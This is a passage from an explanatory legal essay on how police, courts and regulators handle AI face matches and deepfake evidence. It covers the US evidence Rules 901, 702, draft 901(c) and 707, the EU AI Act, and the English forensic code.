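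Contacting suspects early sometimes lets them flee or destroy evidence, but officers can check licence-plate cameras without telling anyone, and can seek bank or phone records through a court. In England they can also invite a suspect to a voluntary interview. The risk that a violent suspect might attack again could justify a faster arrest, but officers should then make the same checks in the first hours of custody. Before jailing Osorio in the Kentucky case that ID Tech reported, police could have tried to find out whether he had been at the bank.

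These checks are a small burden compared with six months in jail. They also help the victim, because police are not searching for the offender while they hold a lookalike.

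## Whether courts and laws screen out unreliable results

If police don't check a result, a judge may be the next person who can stop it from harming someone. How closely the judge looks depends on what a party wants to show the jury. If prosecutors offer a bystander's phone video of an assault in an American federal court, they must authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which concerns whether the video is what they say it is. If either side offers a detector's report on the video, the judge should also consider whether the software's conclusion is reliable, under the much stricter standard that Rule 702 sets for expert evidence.

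### The low threshold for a recording

Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is genuine. The judge doesn't decide whether it is. Suppose the bystander testifies that she filmed the attack, but the judge thinks there is only a 30% chance that the video is real. The judge should still let the jury see it if a reasonable juror could believe her. By contrast, a party offering expert evidence has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not reliable, so a 30% chance of being reliable would not be enough.

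The low threshold saves time because most exhibits are undisputed, and the other side can still challenge a doubtful one in front of the jury. It works less well when a truthful witness can't tell that a video is fake.

*State v. Amyda*, a 2026 Iowa Supreme Court case, shows how little evidence can be enough for a video to be admitted. Investigators had no source device, but the video was admitted because the victim recognised details in it, and there was no evidence that anybody had fabricated it. Such recognition is stronger evidence when few other people knew the details, as with a scar that few have seen. Recognising a bedroom is weaker evidence if photographs of it are online, because image and video generators can start from a real photograph.

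In a prosecution for making or sharing a deepfake, the same uncertainty helps the defendant, because the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the material is fake. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first such prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it has become to prove that AI generated something. But the acquittal doesn't establish that the jury thought the material might be real, because jurors don't explain their verdicts and New Hampshire's deepfake law also requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly and meant to cause harm.

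A detector alone would rarely be enough for a conviction. The best system in Yu and colleagues' test of real-world fakes had a likelihood ratio of 38. If the other evidence made a fake and a genuine video equally likely, a flag from that system would raise the probability of a fake to 97%. If the other evidence put the odds of a fake at 1 to 100, a flag would raise the probability to only 28%. Prosecutors would do better to find the prompt, the source photograph or the account used to make the video.

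### Calling a genuine video fake

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage someone gains by calling genuine evidence fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, warned in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could falsely claim that police body-camera footage had been tampered with. He thought the claim might persuade people in places where the police are not trusted.

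A defendant's unsupported claim that a video is fake is weak evidence, and it becomes weaker as more people learn about deepfakes. Suppose 80% of defendants facing a fake video call it fake, as do 10% of those facing a genuine one. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the second figure rose to 60% because every lawyer had learned the argument, the ratio would fall to 1.3. Honest defendants would suffer most, since judges would have heard the same claim from many people who were lying.

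The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, published guidance on AI and digital evidence on 20 October 2026. It includes checklists for judges to use when AI may have created or altered evidence, according to Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The guidance isn't binding and creates no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges should use the rest of the evidence to decide a claim that something is fake, rather than accept the claim just because the technology exists or dismiss it out of hand.

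The guidance includes *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision. The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but it rejected claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage, because nothing supported them.

American judges have similar powers. In 2019 a federal appeal court upheld a trial judge's decision to stop a defendant from demonstrating how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his own case. In 2021 a federal court in New York set aside a judgment because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

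It is sensible to require support for a claim that a video is fake, but the requirement can be unfair to a defendant when the video really is fake. He may have only his own denial to offer, especially if the police hold the only good copy. A judge who wants specific reasons should first make sure that the defendant can have the original file examined, as a proposal for the International Criminal Court also recommends.

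### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules has drafted Rule 901(c) to handle claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The party making the claim would first need to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

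This is how the draft would apply to a video that one witness says is genuine:

| What the challenger offers | Result under Rule 901 now | Result under draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim that it is a deepfake | The jury sees the video | The jury sees the video |
| Credible evidence of fabrication, but weaker than the evidence that it is genuine | The jury sees the video | The jury sees the video |
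| Evidence of fabrication as strong as the evidence that it is genuine | The jury sees the video | The judge excludes the video |

The draft would not have helped the defendant in *Amyda*, because there was no evidence of fabrication. But Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thought it would change the results of two other cases. He described a federal case in Virginia in which the court relied on a witness's word to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. In the other case, in New York, the appeal court excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had properly authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that this would make parties prove in every case that their videos weren't deepfakes.

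A challenger would probably start by running the video through a detector, and the draft doesn't settle whether an alert would be enough. An alert from a weak detector shouldn't be enough by itself. An alert obtained by trying all three free detectors in Ali's test has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.6 (95.7 ÷ 20.7). If the other evidence put the odds of a fake at 1 to 20, the alert would raise the probability to 19%. Judges aren't bound by most evidence rules when deciding whether to admit evidence, so a judge could arguably consider an alert even if the software was too unreliable for a jury to hear about it.

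A well-funded litigant could hire an expert to make a stronger case, but a public defender might have to ask the court for the money first. Because the draft requires notice, the public defender would also have to reveal part of the defence before trial.

The Justice Department doubts that the notice requirement would work in criminal cases. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, predicted that because judges are reluctant to make defendants disclose their strategy, they would routinely excuse defendants from the requirement. She also worried that someone charged over AI-generated child abuse images might try to exclude the images as inauthentic. Capra replied that the rule wouldn't apply, since prosecutors in such a case admit the images are fabricated.

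Shapiro argued that courts have handled edited photographs for years under the existing rules. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has held a similar view since 2020, according to Starling Lab (2026).

One committee member thought a defendant was more likely than the government to offer a deepfake. In her example, the defence plays a video at trial that prosecutors have never seen, showing a prosecution witness doing something damaging. She still considered the rule premature, partly because knowingly offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. Capra replied that the jury would see such a video under the current rules, so the draft would give prosecutors more protection.

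The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI. Capra argued that other fakes are much easier to detect, but this isn't always true. Someone who carefully removes a parked car from a picture by hand may leave very little for an examiner to find. If a party challenged that picture, it would only have to meet the ordinary low threshold, whereas if AI had made the same edit, the challenger could demand the higher one. The two sides might first have to argue about whether the editor used generative AI.

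### How often judges see the problem

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether anyone had raised a deepfake challenge in their courts. About 45% replied, a total of 931 judges, and only 15 of them (1.6%) had dealt with one. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft does. A narrow majority still wanted the rules amended.

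The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which handle most American criminal cases. It is good evidence that federal judges aren't overwhelmed with deepfake disputes, but it can't show how many fakes have reached a jury.

The committee decided in May 2026 that an amendment wasn't yet warranted. It plans to keep a polished draft ready, because changing a federal rule takes years and the technology could make the problem common much sooner.

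### Applying the expert evidence test to a detector

Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to satisfy the judge that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that help a judge assess a method, none of which is decisive on its own.

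Suppose an examiner wants to tell a jury that Hive's commercial detector flagged a defendant's alibi photograph as AI-generated. In Ali's test, that detector identified 84% of the fakes with no false positives.

| *Daubert* factor | Evidence in favour | Problem for this photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Anyone with access can run it on known files | The test covered one generator, which may not be the one in dispute |
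| Have other experts reviewed published work on it? | Researchers have published work on detection in general | A company may not publish how its current model works |
| What is its error rate? | No false positives in 200 photographs | The photographs dated from 2004 to early 2014 |
| Do standards control how people use it? | A laboratory can fix the version, settings and threshold | The vendor may update the model between analysis and trial |
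| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | Many accept detectors as a source of leads | Far fewer would accept a flag as proof |

The error rate is the figure most likely to mislead a court. Finding no errors in 200 photographs is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Even at that rate, a flag would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 56 (84% ÷ 1.5%). But the error rate applies only to photographs similar to those tested. If the alibi picture came from a 2025 phone and was sent through a messaging app, the examiner would need a test on pictures like that.

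Rule 702 gives a judge a clear basis for insisting on this, because it requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. The judge could also admit only part of the evidence, for example by letting an examiner who had run a suitable test report the likelihood ratio but not tell the jury that the photograph is fake.

The committee amended the rule in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh instead of deciding first whether they were met. Some states don't use *Daubert* and look mainly at general acceptance. Washington is one of them, so general acceptance was central when the judge in *Puloka* excluded an AI-enhanced video.

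Rules 901 and 702 together can put someone who disputes a video at a disadvantage. Prosecutors may need only a witness to get the video before a jury, while a defendant who wants to use a detector against it has to prove that the detector is reliable. The strict test for detectors is justified because most of them do badly on realistic material. The low threshold for the video is harder to justify when the defendant has other credible evidence that it is fake, and draft Rule 901(c) would fix that problem.

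### When nobody can explain the software

Rule 702 applies to an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion. It may not apply if a police technician with no expertise runs the software, prints the result and tells the court what it was. Furman gives the example of a face match presented by somebody who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The defence lawyer can't cross-examine the software, and this witness can't explain how it produced the match.

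A certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't solve this, because an authentic printout can still contain a wrong conclusion.

Draft Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released a first version for public comment in August 2025. It received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The first version covered all "machine-generated" evidence. Most commenters thought this was too broad, so the committee limited the second version to artificial intelligence.

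The second version would also require reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

The notes to the draft suggest what a judge should examine. For the technician's face match, the judge would consider, among other things, whether the software's training pictures adequately represent people like the defendant, and whether anyone had tested the software on images as poor as the probe image. The judge would also consider whether independent researchers had access to the system, whether the defence had enough information about it, and whether anybody could reproduce the search.

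Many neural networks produce results that nobody can fully explain, so they can't satisfy a demand for reasons. Under the notes, a judge should usually exclude output from a process that nobody can explain. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes a way round this, in which a party could show how developers trained the system and use validation studies to establish that it makes few errors. Supporters of tested detectors make the same argument, and it depends just as much here on testing with material like that in the case.

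The new wording may have narrowed the rule too far. Software that matches a photograph to a camera by sensor noise can use fixed formulas, without learning from examples. A lawyer might argue that this software isn't artificial intelligence, although it can also match a photograph to the wrong device. The original "machine-generated" wording would have covered it more clearly.

### Supporters and opponents of Rule 707

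Supporters say the rule addresses a problem courts already have. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are now offering AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers backed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

*Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department disagreed, believing that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. In the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), a witness reported searching the case law and finding no example of anyone trying to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

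That search provides limited evidence about police software, because most detectors and face-search systems analyse pictures rather than generate them. Many trial rulings also never appear in case-law databases.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, objected in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the first version of the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party might read it as permission to replace an expert with a printout. The second version reduces this risk by ordinarily requiring an expert.

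That requirement gives the defence lawyer a person to cross-examine about the threshold and the error rate. But a defendant who wants to show that a detector flagged the prosecution's video would also need an expert, who may be expensive.

### What happened after May 2026

The committee declined to advance Rule 707 in May 2026 and asked for expert advice on both drafts at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years after that, whatever its final wording.

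The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether either rule was needed and how to make it workable, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. That month, OpenAI warned that courts may have no reliable way to recognise deepfake evidence, International Business Times UK reported in *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

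The warning doesn't seem to have sped up rulemaking. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project. It cites concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, federal judges have to use the existing Rules 702 and 901.

### The EU AI Act

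The European Union regulates some police software before anyone offers its results in court. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting a crime.

It isn't certain that the high-risk category for evaluating the reliability of evidence includes deepfake detectors. I think it does, at least when the result affects what happens to a piece of evidence, because a detector that helps a prosecutor decide whether to trust a video is evaluating the reliability of evidence in the ordinary sense of those words. A vendor could argue that lawmakers meant to leave detectors out. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, listed police deepfake detection as a separate high-risk use, but national governments removed it during the negotiations and it isn't in the final list.

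A program that only sorts a seized phone's pictures for an examiner might fall outside this category under an exception for preparatory tasks. The exception applies only if the system poses no significant risk to people's rights, which would be hard to claim if the software could remove a photograph of a real abused child from the queue. Steganalysis is probably outside the category too, because it looks for hidden evidence and doesn't assess whether evidence is reliable.

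The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use sufficiently representative training and test data, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The maker must also design the system so that people can oversee it and it logs its operation automatically. Police who use it must assign trained people to supervise it and keep the logs for at least six months, though a criminal case can easily last longer.

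These duties give a defence lawyer something to ask for, but they don't guarantee an accurate detector. The Act sets no maximum false-positive rate. The maker of software that evaluates evidence normally checks the software's compliance itself, so a court shouldn't treat the required CE mark as proof of independent testing. Police systems are listed in a non-public part of the EU's register, so a defendant can't look them up.

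The Act has more specific rules on face search. Police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone. They generally need a judge or another independent authority to approve a search of stored footage for a particular suspect. But they don't need approval for an initial search to identify a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime. Most of the known wrongful arrests began with this kind of search. The Act also bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV.

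That ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves the date for these police uses to 2 December 2027. For older systems used by public authorities, the original Act set a deadline of 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use a detector it bought in 2025 for years before the maker had to meet the new standards.

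### The Forensic Science Regulator's code

England and Wales regulate users of the software more than the software itself. The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice, which has had legal force since October 2023, covers listed forensic activities, including extracting data from phones and computers. A laboratory doing this work must show that each method is fit for its purpose before using it in a case, and must check it again after a significant change.

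A laboratory that meant to use a deepfake detector on compressed CCTV clips would need test results from such clips, not just the vendor's accuracy figure. It would also have to consider whether a new version of the model needed retesting. Many listed activities require accreditation, in which an outside body inspects the laboratory's competence and procedures but doesn't certify that every result is right.

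Breaking the code doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible. Examiners must declare in their reports whether they complied, and a court can take a failure to comply into account. The judge still decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury. The regulator can also investigate a laboratory and order it to stop work that puts justice at risk, which could protect people whose cases never reach trial.

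### Arrests and guilty pleas

Trial rules do very little to protect someone arrested on a bad lead. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply when a judge issues an arrest or search warrant, when a grand jury considers charges, or when a court decides on bail. Most states make similar exceptions. A judge can therefore approve an arrest that relies on a face match without hearing how often the software is wrong. Angela Lipps's case ended before any trial judge had to consider whether the match was reliable.

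Draft Rule 707 wouldn't have changed this, because it covers only evidence presented at trial. Prosecutors who used a face search to find a suspect can leave the search out of their case and call the witness who later picked him from a line-up.

The trial rules also don't apply when a defendant pleads guilty. About 90% of federal defendants plead guilty, and about 2% go to trial. A person in jail may have to choose, as Francisco Arteaga did, between taking a plea that gets him home and waiting a long time in jail to challenge the software.

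Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a defendant can challenge a warrant afterwards by showing that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, and that the warrant would have lacked probable cause without the false statement. A warrant based on a false match would usually survive that challenge if the officer honestly believed the match. It would be safer for officers to tell the judge, when applying for the warrant, that software produced the name, how high the match scored, what the threshold was and what other evidence police had found. The judge could then refuse the warrant until somebody had checked where the suspect was at the time of the crime.
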